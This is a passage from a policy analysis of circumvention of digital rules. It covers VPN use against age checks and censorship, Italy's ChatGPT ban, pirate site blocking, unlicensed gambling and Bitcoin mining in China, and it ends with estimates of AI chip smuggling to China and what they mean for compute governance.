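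The panel also does not include children, whom the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop watching than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. This suggests that the laws would do little to stop teenagers. However, viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without them. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive.

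Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the 51% fall in searches for it that Lang and colleagues found. Two different kinds of data therefore show that a block by the leading site removed only about half of its local use. Total time on all adult sites fell by only 8%.

### Free VPNs in Beijing

China's national block is much older and broader, and the state applies it to the network itself. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much of its effect depends on people being unable to get past it. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes their field experiment with about 1,400 university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. They gave randomly chosen students free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months and left the others under the usual censorship.

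Only 55% of students offered a free tool for getting past the block activated it, despite repeated reminders, according to a passage from Chen and Yang's study reproduced in a Chinese-language essay, *媒體審查真的有助於威權統治嗎* (2021). This suggests that cost and difficulty were not all that kept students behind the block. The essay adds that Chen and Yang set aside students who had already been getting past the block and used them as a baseline for comparison. The 55% therefore covers only students who had not yet found their own way round, and who were presumably less keen to.

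Students with access to banned news also didn't necessarily read it. Chen and Yang encouraged some of the students who had a free tool to visit foreign news sites, for instance by sending them summaries of *New York Times* articles and running quizzes with prizes. The American Economic Association reports that around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, a politically sensitive date, the encouraged students spent an average of nine minutes on the newspaper's site, compared with about two for those given only access.

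The encouragement had a lasting effect on demand. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access, according to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting past censorship. Many students, then, wanted to get round the block only once they knew what was behind it.

The participants were students in one city a decade ago, so the percentages aren't an estimate of national VPN use in China today. But the random assignment does show that a block can keep out many people who could easily get past it. A government that mainly wants to limit what most citizens read can tolerate a lot of circumvention by the minority who care most, but the same block would fail if it had to keep that minority out.

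### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT affected people who had already used it. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy in response and restored the service about four weeks later.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% compared with that of programmers elsewhere in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered.

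The recovery could mean that they had got back to ChatGPT or that they had returned to working without it, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at daily Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Using a synthetic control built from other countries, they found that the ban significantly increased the use of tools for bypassing blocks. This supports the idea that people got round the ban quickly, although the data cover the whole population and don't show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users got back in.

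The drop in output after the ban is less certain than the surge in the use of bypass tools. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the ban again, using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

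In compute governance, the Italian case is most relevant to controls on who may use an AI service or a remote data centre. ChatGPT was still running abroad, and Italian programmers only had to get past a check on where their connection seemed to come from. They didn't need to obtain chips or copy the model.

### Speed, settled levels and small obstacles

People start using circumvention tools within days if the tools already exist. Italian interest in bypass tools rose during a four-week ban, and the response to Pornhub's closures was close to its full size after one week. A regulator who waits for annual statistics would miss most of the adjustment. This speed depends on cheap, readily available VPNs, which companies had built for other purposes long before these rules existed.

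Later changes in circumvention are less predictable. British VPN use fell after its peak, but circumvention among Australian teenagers rose, so a study of the ban that ended in April would have overstated its effect. This may be because British adults who installed a VPN in a hurry found it a nuisance or decided that an age check was not so bad, whereas Australian teenagers found that their friends were still online and that nothing happened to those who stayed. Even the American estimates cover only the first two months after each closure, a short period from which to infer a settled level.

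Small obstacles deterred people with weak demand. Nearly half of the Beijing students left a free tool unused. In the United States, a fifth of the time people had spent on restricted sites disappeared altogether, even though large unrestricted sites were free. British children who had got round a check said that harder checks (44%), the risk of a permanent account ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%) might put them off in future. Only 12% said nothing would. The question was hypothetical, but the answers fit with what the students and the adult viewers did.

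An AI company that wants to train a leading model has a much stronger motive to get round controls than most people in these studies had. It resembles the Italian programmers, or the Beijing students who had already found their own way past the block before the experiment began. The fact that 45% of students ignored a free VPN is therefore no reason to expect 45% of AI developers to give up when faced with a control. The high circumvention rates are just as hard to apply to AI developers, because a VPN costs a few dollars a month and takes minutes to set up, and nobody in the British, Australian or American studies faced a penalty for using one.

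## Businesses that move offshore or underground: piracy, gambling and Bitcoin mining

A person can get round an age check alone by using a VPN. Other digital rules fail because the supplier moves out of reach or hides. Pirate sites change their addresses, casinos take bets from abroad, and Bitcoin miners keep operating in secret. These cases are closer to compute governance than age checks are, because chip smugglers and operators of hidden data centres would also be suppliers.

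### Blocking pirate sites in Britain

British courts can order internet providers to block websites that help people copy films and television illegally. The providers then stop connecting their customers to the sites' addresses, but the sites keep running, often from abroad.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared three rounds of these blocks. In 2012, courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. The providers had to block 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. The study used data from a market research company that recorded which sites its panel members visited from their computers. Everyone faced the same blocks, but frequent users of the blocked sites lost more, so Danaher and colleagues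 tested whether the heaviest users changed their behaviour most.

| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid legal streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up at torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down at file-hosting sites, no fall at torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

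All three rounds of blocking kept most people off the blocked sites, but only the larger rounds moved people to legal services. Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but after losing 19 they may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk a virus. The 2013 results support this explanation over fear of the law. Many of the sites blocked that year were lists of links to files held by hosting services, and visits to those services fell. Fear of the law should also have reduced visits to torrent sites, which help users download from one another, but those visits did not fall.

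The change in total piracy is harder to establish. Danaher and colleagues conclude that it fell after the 2013 and 2014 blocks, but they don't say by how much, partly because heavy users were already visiting the unblocked sites less before the 2014 block. Their published averages for 2014 imply a fall of about a quarter, from roughly 9 visits per person per month to 6.6. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it includes any decline that would have happened without the block.

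The Pirate Bay figures are also ambiguous. The heaviest users' visits to the site fell from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the lost visits. But one visit can produce many downloads, and the data may not count people who reached The Pirate Bay through a copy at another address. A separate study by Poort and colleagues found no lasting fall in total piracy after Dutch providers blocked the same site.

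Such copies, called mirrors or proxies, appeared almost immediately. In July 2012, a large British provider told the BBC that file-sharing traffic on its network had returned to nearly its usual level within about a week of the block. Even closing a site completely may disrupt piracy for only a few weeks. After German authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular list of links to pirated films, in June 2011, a successor with a similar name opened the following month. The films were stored elsewhere, so its operators only had to rebuild the list.

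Removing the stored files worked better. When US authorities closed Megaupload, which held more than 25 million gigabytes of mostly pirated material, links all over the internet stopped working. Danaher and Smith found that Hollywood's digital revenues then rose by 6.5–8.5%. Continued enforcement also mattered. A Swedish law that made it easier to take file-sharers to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal once enforcement weakened.

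The gains from blocking were modest. Most people rarely used legal streaming services at the time, so a 7–12% rise meant one extra viewing session per affected person every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues tracked only the three months after each block, which is too short to show whether people later found new pirate sites. An earlier version of the 2014 analysis, *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), reported no rise in visits to unblocked sites, whereas the later study reported a fall. Another account of the 2014 blocks, quoted in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Interest in VPNs, Research Shows* (2020), reported a 10% rise in videos viewed on free, ad-supported legal services, which the later study did not measure.

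In the newest evaluation, from February 2024, Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang found that legal viewing rose by roughly 3–8% after mass blocks in India and Brazil, a little less than in Britain. The American film industry's trade body helps fund the research centre behind much of this work. Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees the right to publish whatever the results.

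Six companies controlled nearly all of Britain's internet connections, so courts could block sites for almost every household through them. Courts had no similar control over the piracy sites themselves. Chip controls also rely on a few companies, but they restrict the supply itself, so they are more like the closure of Megaupload than a block on a website. Leaked model weights are more like a pirated film, because anyone who has a copy can upload them again.

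### Gambling firms that operate without a licence

Many European countries let companies offer online gambling if they get a licence, pay tax and follow rules that protect players. Regulators judge these systems by the channelisation rate, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed firms. A rate of 85% means that 15% of gambling takes place with unlicensed firms.

That 15% is only roughly a circumvention rate, because not all unlicensed online gambling is illegal in Sweden (Spelinspektionen, 2025). A foreign casino needs a Swedish licence only if it targets Sweden, but Spelinspektionen, the Swedish gambling regulator, counts play at unlicensed sites whether or not they target Sweden.

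The rate also depends heavily on whether it counts players or money. The money measures in the table use revenue (stakes minus winnings), except the Swedish one, which uses the amount survey respondents said they staked the last time they gambled.

| Measure | Period | Share with licensed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, online players | July–December 2025 | 91% or 95% |
| Netherlands, online revenue, spring report | July–December 2025 | 53% |
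| Netherlands, online revenue, autumn report | All of 2025 | 59% |
| Sweden, players, by survey | 2025 | 94% |
| Sweden, money, by survey | 2025 | 89% |
| Sweden, money, by web traffic | 2025 | 78% |
| Sweden, online casinos only, money, by web traffic | 2025 | 68% |

The first two Dutch figures come from *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), a report by the Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit. It estimates that about 480,000 people a month gambled only with licensed firms, 30,000 only with unlicensed ones and 20,000 with both. The player rate is 91% if people who used both count as outside the licensed system, and 95% if they count as inside it.

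Licensed firms earned €602 million in those six months. If that was 53% of the market, unlicensed firms earned about €534 million from a tenth as many people. Their customers would have lost an average of around €1,800 a month each, compared with €200 at licensed firms. Kansspelautoriteit also concludes that players on illegal sites lose far more on average. Part of the gap could be error, because the two rates come from different data. The player count relies on tracking software installed by a panel with only about 300 online gamblers, roughly 30 of whom would have used an unlicensed site.

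The revenue estimate is based on how often people search Google for each gambling firm, and someone appears to have tampered with the search data. Searches for three unlicensed firms rose so steeply that the estimated size of the illegal market quadrupled within a few months, before halving. The regulator found no other explanation, so it suspected manipulation and removed the firms from its calculation. This suggests that illegal firms can distort the data used to measure them, as well as hide their activity.

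Even without tampering, estimates of licensed firms' share of revenue are unstable. For the first half of 2025, the annual report from Kansspelautoriteit (2026) gave 49%, which the regulator later revised to 56%. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026), an account of the autumn report, gives 59% for the whole year, up from 54% in 2024. The spring report had instead described a slow decline. The safest reading is that unlicensed firms take between 40% and 50% of the money and that the trend is still uncertain.

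The Dutch gambling regulator's main target doesn't measure how much money goes to illegal firms. Kansspelautoriteit's *Toezichtagenda 2026* (2026) aims for at least 90% of players to use licensed firms, which the regulator estimates they already do. It also aims to reduce what illegal firms earn from Dutch players, but sets no figure. Judging a compute rule by the share of developers that comply could similarly miss how much compute the others use.

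Sweden opened its gambling market to licensed competition in 2019, when officials put the channelisation rate (the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators) well below 50%. Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) estimates the rate at 86% for 2023, 85% for 2024 and 84% for 2025. Licensing seems to have drawn much of the trade into the legal market, though the estimation methods have changed since the first figure.

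The 84% is the average of the survey and web-traffic results. The survey relies on gamblers, who often don't know whether a site has a licence. The traffic method understates the licensed share because it generally leaves out apps, which bring licensed firms 38% of their online revenue and which unlicensed firms rarely have. But it also assumes that each visit to an unlicensed site brings in as much revenue as a visit to a licensed one. If unlicensed visits brought in twice as much, the traffic estimate of the licensed share would fall from 78% to about 64%.

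Who leaves the licensed system matters as much as how many people leave. Swedes can bar themselves from all licensed gambling through a national register, and licensed firms must turn them away. Among people whose latest bet was with an unlicensed firm, 13% said they went there because they were barred. This was the most common specific reason, although only 53 people answered, so 13% is about seven people. The people the rule exists to protect are the most likely to evade it. Compute controls have a similar weakness if the developers most determined to build a forbidden model are also the most willing to leave the regulated market.

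Some Dutch players also appear to get round deposit limits while staying with licensed firms. Since October 2024, these limits have applied to each firm separately. In late 2025, the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million even though the number of players fell, and the regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, thinks some people may be spreading their money across several accounts. A compute threshold that applies separately to each company or site would encourage the same kind of avoidance.

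Offshore hosting makes unlicensed gambling hard to stop. The Swedish regulator has identified 2,186 unlicensed sites, of which 334 belong to firms it has banned from the country. Those firms still receive 10% of the visits it counts. Michel Groothuizen, chair of the Dutch regulator, calls it "naïve" to expect a national body to defeat a cross-border black market (Tupikova, *KSA Chairman*, 2026). He wants European action because the firms and their infrastructure are international (Driessen, *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken*, 2026). Unlicensed firms also avoid the Dutch gambling tax, which rose from 30.5% of revenue to 37.8% in two steps between 2024 and 2026 (Kansspelautoriteit, *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting*, 2026).

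Regulators may have more success targeting the companies that serve these firms. Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden* describes a report by ATG, a licensed Swedish betting company, which found that 14 of the 20 most-visited unlicensed sites used the same software suppliers as licensed firms, and eight offered direct payments through Swedish banks. ATG would benefit from tougher enforcement against its rivals, but these facts are easy to check. A supplier that also serves the licensed market has a legitimate business to lose, as Nvidia and TSMC do in the chip trade.

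### Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a government trying to ban large-scale computing. Miners run specialised machines that guess a number trillions of times a second. Whoever finds a valid number first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new bitcoins. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. A mine can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as a town.

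In May 2021, China's central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, citing financial risk. Provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and a nationwide ban followed in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, had been tracking each country's share of the global hash rate. The final row of the table comes from Hashrate Index, an industry data service cited by Reuters, and uses a different method.

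| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | about 14% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen a long way before the crackdown, so the fairest baseline is 44%. Against that baseline, China had regained half of its share within four months.

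The Cambridge researchers inferred miners' locations from internet addresses. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines many people's guesses and divides the winnings, and each machine has to connect to it. A few large pools gave the researchers totals by country, based on where those connections seemed to come from. These pools handled less than half of the world's mining, so the estimates assume that members of other pools were spread across countries in a similar way.

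This method misplaces miners who use a VPN or another relay. The researchers saw signs of this even before the rebound, when Germany and Ireland showed more mining than their known mines could explain. China's jump from zero to 22% in one month was also too fast to come from newly built mines. The Cambridge team concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign relays during the crackdown and switched to relays inside China as they grew more confident.

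But concealment can't explain most of the initial fall. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hash rate from how quickly miners add to Bitcoin's record, and using a VPN doesn't affect that estimate. The global rate fell by 38% in June 2021. If China had 44% of the total and nobody elsewhere added machines, about six-sevenths of Chinese mining stopped, at least for a time. Many of the machines then went abroad. The US share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and the global hash rate had recovered by around the end of the year. This displacement was a success for a government worried about its own banks and electricity, but a treaty meant to stop mining everywhere would have reduced it for only about six months.

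China's 14% share of worldwide mining in October 2025 also understates how much mining has returned, because the worldwide total grew so much after 2021 that this share was roughly twice the hash rate China had before the ban. Power use may not have risen, though, since newer machines compute far more hashes with the same electricity. Reuters attributed the revival to cheap surplus electricity in some provinces and to data centres with spare capacity.

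#### How the authorities found mines

Chinese officials cracked down on Bitcoin mining mainly through the electricity supply. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tips from the public. Investigators in Jiangsu looked at network traffic instead and found about 4,500 internet addresses involved in mining, around a fifth of which belonged to state bodies. Later that year, the national planning agency told provinces to charge higher electricity prices to institutions that mined on subsidised power.

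These methods work best against large mines on the public grid. The Cambridge researchers reported that the remaining miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. One miner told CNBC in late 2021 that he had split his machines across several sites so that none stood out. Small sites can still add up to a lot of computing. Even if every machine had been among the most efficient on sale, China's estimated hash rate in September 2021 would have required at least 900 megawatts, enough to power several hundred thousand H100 chips.

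Some local officials also had reasons to protect mines, which bought surplus electricity and brought in investment. The most serious known case is that of Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province. A court found that he had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity and had its consumption disguised in official statistics. He received a life sentence in 2023 for this and for taking bribes. Power records could have revealed the mine, but the people with access to them were helping to hide it.

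#### Why mining is easier to hide than AI training

Each Bitcoin mining machine can guess without knowing what any other machine is doing, and sends its pool only a few short messages a minute. An owner can therefore put ten machines in each of a hundred buildings, connect them by ordinary broadband and lose almost no output. If one building loses power or the police raid it, the machines in the others keep mining.

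The thousands of chips in a large AI training run usually have to combine their results after every step. For Llama 3.1-405B, one full set of adjustments is as large as the model file, 810 gigabytes. Sending it once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 1.8 hours, and a run of that size needs around a million steps, so communication alone would take about two centuries. The newer training methods that concern Rahman reduce this problem, but they don't make the sites as independent of each other as mining machines are.

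Miners also earn money every day, so a miner who expects the police within a year can still make a profit. A developer gets little from an unfinished model and has to keep the same large group of chips running for months. But miners have to contact a pool to be paid steadily, which let the Cambridge researchers count them, while a developer training a model in secret has no such reason to contact an outsider.

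## Estimating how many AI chips are smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled AI chips directly, so analysts infer the total from cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and from traders who sell banned chips inside China. Epoch AI used both kinds of evidence for the most detailed estimate, the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

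### Sellers times volume

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though they thought the true number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Later estimates built on the approach in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, their June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

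The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle of these totals.

Most of the smuggled chips in Grunewald and Fist's estimate go through small traders, who buy them through shell companies in third countries. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted about 70 distributors openly advertising banned Nvidia chips in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. Some of these sellers might be fake, and other sellers might not advertise, so they used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers in their simulation. They assumed that sellers averaged between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

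A reader can roughly reconstruct the median from these ranges by taking the geometric mean of each (the square root of the product of its two ends), which is a sensible midpoint when the top of a range is many times the bottom. The midpoints are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month.

**75 sellers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year**

The simulation also allowed for a second route, in which one to ten real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia serve as fronts. Each would order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers relied on the small traders alone, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that this whole picture was wrong. The second route and the allowance for error presumably explain most of the gap between 117,000 and 140,000.

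The weakest input is the volume per seller. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips, about a tenth of the published median. They extended their range above this because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, as well as monthly orders in the hundreds. But they accept that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. They also say they modelled how smuggling could succeed and so probably underestimated its difficulties.

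Other evidence suggests that 15,000 is too low. In written testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited eight smuggling networks that had each shown journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One known order was for 2,400 chips at $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, those eight networks alone had moved at least 16,000 chips by mid-2024. The marketplace search found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among the listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing were real and had the average stock, about 98,000 chips would be on offer. Some listings were surely fake, but the largest deals probably never appear on a public marketplace.

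The estimate also rose a lot in less than two years. Simulations in CNAS (2023) ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, and the same two analysts gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year is 11 times that number, mainly because journalists had since found a much larger trade.

### The list of alleged diversions

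Epoch AI also estimates smuggling at the point where chips leave the lawful supply chain. It compiled 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten other cases | just under 30,000 | just under 30,000 |
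| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

US prosecutors accuse some employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to hold 50,000 fewer chips than the company had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The total in H100e is much larger than the number of chips because many of the chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Supermicro chips were B200s. On that assumption, the 40,000 B200s equal 100,000 H100e, and the other 40,000 chips bring the total to 140,000 H100e.

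Two cases therefore supply almost 90% of the list. Whatever an analyst believes about those two largely determines the result.

### From allegations to a total

An allegation may be false, and diverted chips may never reach China. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Applying that discount and the central detection rate of 25% to the list gives a simple estimate:

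**282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e**

But Epoch AI's own median from the diversion evidence is only about 530,000, largely because it discounts the two biggest cases further. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China, but another passage puts the share at most of the $2.5 billion total, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is missing stock rather than a criminal charge, it uses a range of zero to all 50,000 chips.

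Taking the middle of each range lowers the Supermicro case to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to about 55,000. The list's total falls to roughly 191,000, and the same calculation then gives about 610,000. The rest of the difference probably comes from the simulation, since the median of many random draws isn't generally equal to the result of combining the middle value of every input.

The detection rate affects the estimate more than any of these discounts, and Epoch AI gives two different ranges for it. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The medians are almost the same, so the choice of range hardly affects the central estimate, but it matters more at the low end. A median estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100e at 25% detection implies that investigators have found about 130,000 H100e of real smuggling.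 The total would be about 165,000 if they had found 80% of it, and about 220,000 if they had found 60%.

Using a single detection rate also assumes that a huge operation and a small trader are equally likely to get caught. Suppose instead that investigators find half of the smuggling by large operations and a tenth of the rest. After the discounts, the two big cases come to about 129,000 H100e and the other ten to 24,000. Actual smuggling would then be about 258,000 H100e through large operations and 240,000 through small traders, or roughly 500,000 in total. That is close to Epoch AI's figure, but nearly half of the chips would have come through small traders. A uniform rate implies that most came through a few operations on the scale of the Supermicro case.

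### The resale market

The trade is fairly open within China. Dealers advertise restricted Nvidia chips on social media, according to the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025). One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said, "There's no shortage." In the cases that Grunewald and Fist collected, the median price in 2024 was only 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price, and buyers waited weeks rather than months.

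Reporters can observe dealers more easily than diversions, because dealers need to find customers. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each sold, as Grunewald and Fist had done, but with several changes. It widened the range for the number of sellers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them that year. It also raised the upper limit on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when the Financial Times found one dealer that had reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Finally, it scaled up the result to include chips that buyers smuggle for themselves, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips.

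Epoch AI also changed how the simulation treats differences between sellers. Grunewald and Fist drew one average volume for all sellers in each run, so every seller was large or small at the same time and the total varied too much. Drawing each seller's volume independently would make the range too narrow, because large and small sellers would nearly cancel out. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which sellers' volumes differ but tend to rise together in good years and fall together in bad ones.

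The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion method's interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold (counting a transfer from a shell company to its owner as a sale), so the two methods should give the same total. Epoch AI averages their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion method because diversion cases come with specific quantities.

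The blended median of 660,000 is nearer to the higher estimate despite that weighting, because both distributions have a long upper tail and an unusually high draw raises an average by more than an unusually low one reduces it. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. The methods overlap to some degree, since both depend on the same few newspapers, and the Supermicro servers that reporters saw for sale in China may include some of the servers in the indictment. An analyst who thought that one method was right, but didn't know which, would have a range of very roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

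### Shares of China's and the world's compute

The blended estimate of 660,000 H100e is about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI also describes the 282,000 H100e of alleged diversions as roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China got around 1.2 million H100e from those sources. On that basis, smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

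The estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which totals some 20 million H100e, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The interval runs from about 1.5% to 8% of the world total.

Grunewald and Fist reported a much smaller share for 2024 alone. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the training compute China acquired that year and 6% of the compute it acquired for running models. The share is smaller partly because smuggling grew in 2025, and partly because China still had large legal and domestic supplies in 2024, including about a million Nvidia H20s.

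A separate calculation from customs records is consistent with the overall size of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to 1.2 million from other sources gives 1.86 million, or about 9% of the world total. This supports the total for China more than the smuggled part, since errors in the smuggled and non-smuggled figures could offset each other.

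### How well the estimates agree

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a third estimate. It uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a new simulation for 2025. In the table, the figures in brackets are 90% intervals, and the yearly medians need not add up to the median for the whole period.

| Estimate, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Total by end of 2025 |
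|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | about 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows have different 2024 figures for the same 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk treats nearly all of them as H100s or the similar H200s. Epoch AI's conversion to 103,000 follows the original assumption that about a third were older, weaker A100s.

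The type of chip also explains much of the growth in smuggled computing power in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total computing power tripled. The average smuggled chip went from slightly weaker than an H100 to 1.7 times as powerful as one, which accounts for more than half of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale.

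The three estimates agree more closely than their methods justify. The two later ones borrow from Grunewald and Fist, and all three draw on the same newspaper investigations. A single discovery can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

ChinaTalk's estimate of the total compute available to China, about 2.8 million H100e, nearly matched a separate calculation of what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. But the estimate includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad, so the match doesn't show how many chips smugglers brought in. Smuggled chips make up 16% of the 2.8 million H100e, or 25% of the compute physically in China.

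Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on counting sellers or cases. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling the chips is legal in China, so a smuggler has more reason to deceive officials in Malaysia than in China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can also arise innocently, for instance when goods travel through a third place and the two countries record the journey differently. If most of the gap is smuggling, this route alone accounts for a large part of the low-end estimate of 290,000 H100e.

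Evidence of demand is also consistent with a trade of this size. The business news site Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. These plans don't show that the companies have the chips, but they suggest that the companies saw some chance of getting them.

Developers may not be able to use smuggled chips well. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and it is unclear how easily other engineers could keep them running. If more of them sit idle as a result, the amount of usable smuggled compute is smaller than any of these totals.

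### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia, by contrast, has claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The company has also said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald and Fist see some sense in this second claim, because widespread smuggling could lead the US government to extend the ban to countries that chips pass through, which would cost Nvidia lawful sales.

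However, Nvidia earns money when it first sells a chip, wherever the chip goes later. Grunewald and Fist also argue that US law gives exporters a reason to know as little as possible about their customers, because only wilful violations are crimes. The claim that there is no evidence is also hard to defend now that one case on Epoch AI's list, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, includes a plea deal.

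The more serious dispute is about Megaspeed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". But Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. In October 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks.

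If Nvidia is right about Megaspeed, that case does not belong on Epoch AI's list, and the rough estimate after discounts would fall from 610,000 H100e to about 435,000. That would still be far more smuggling than Nvidia has acknowledged.

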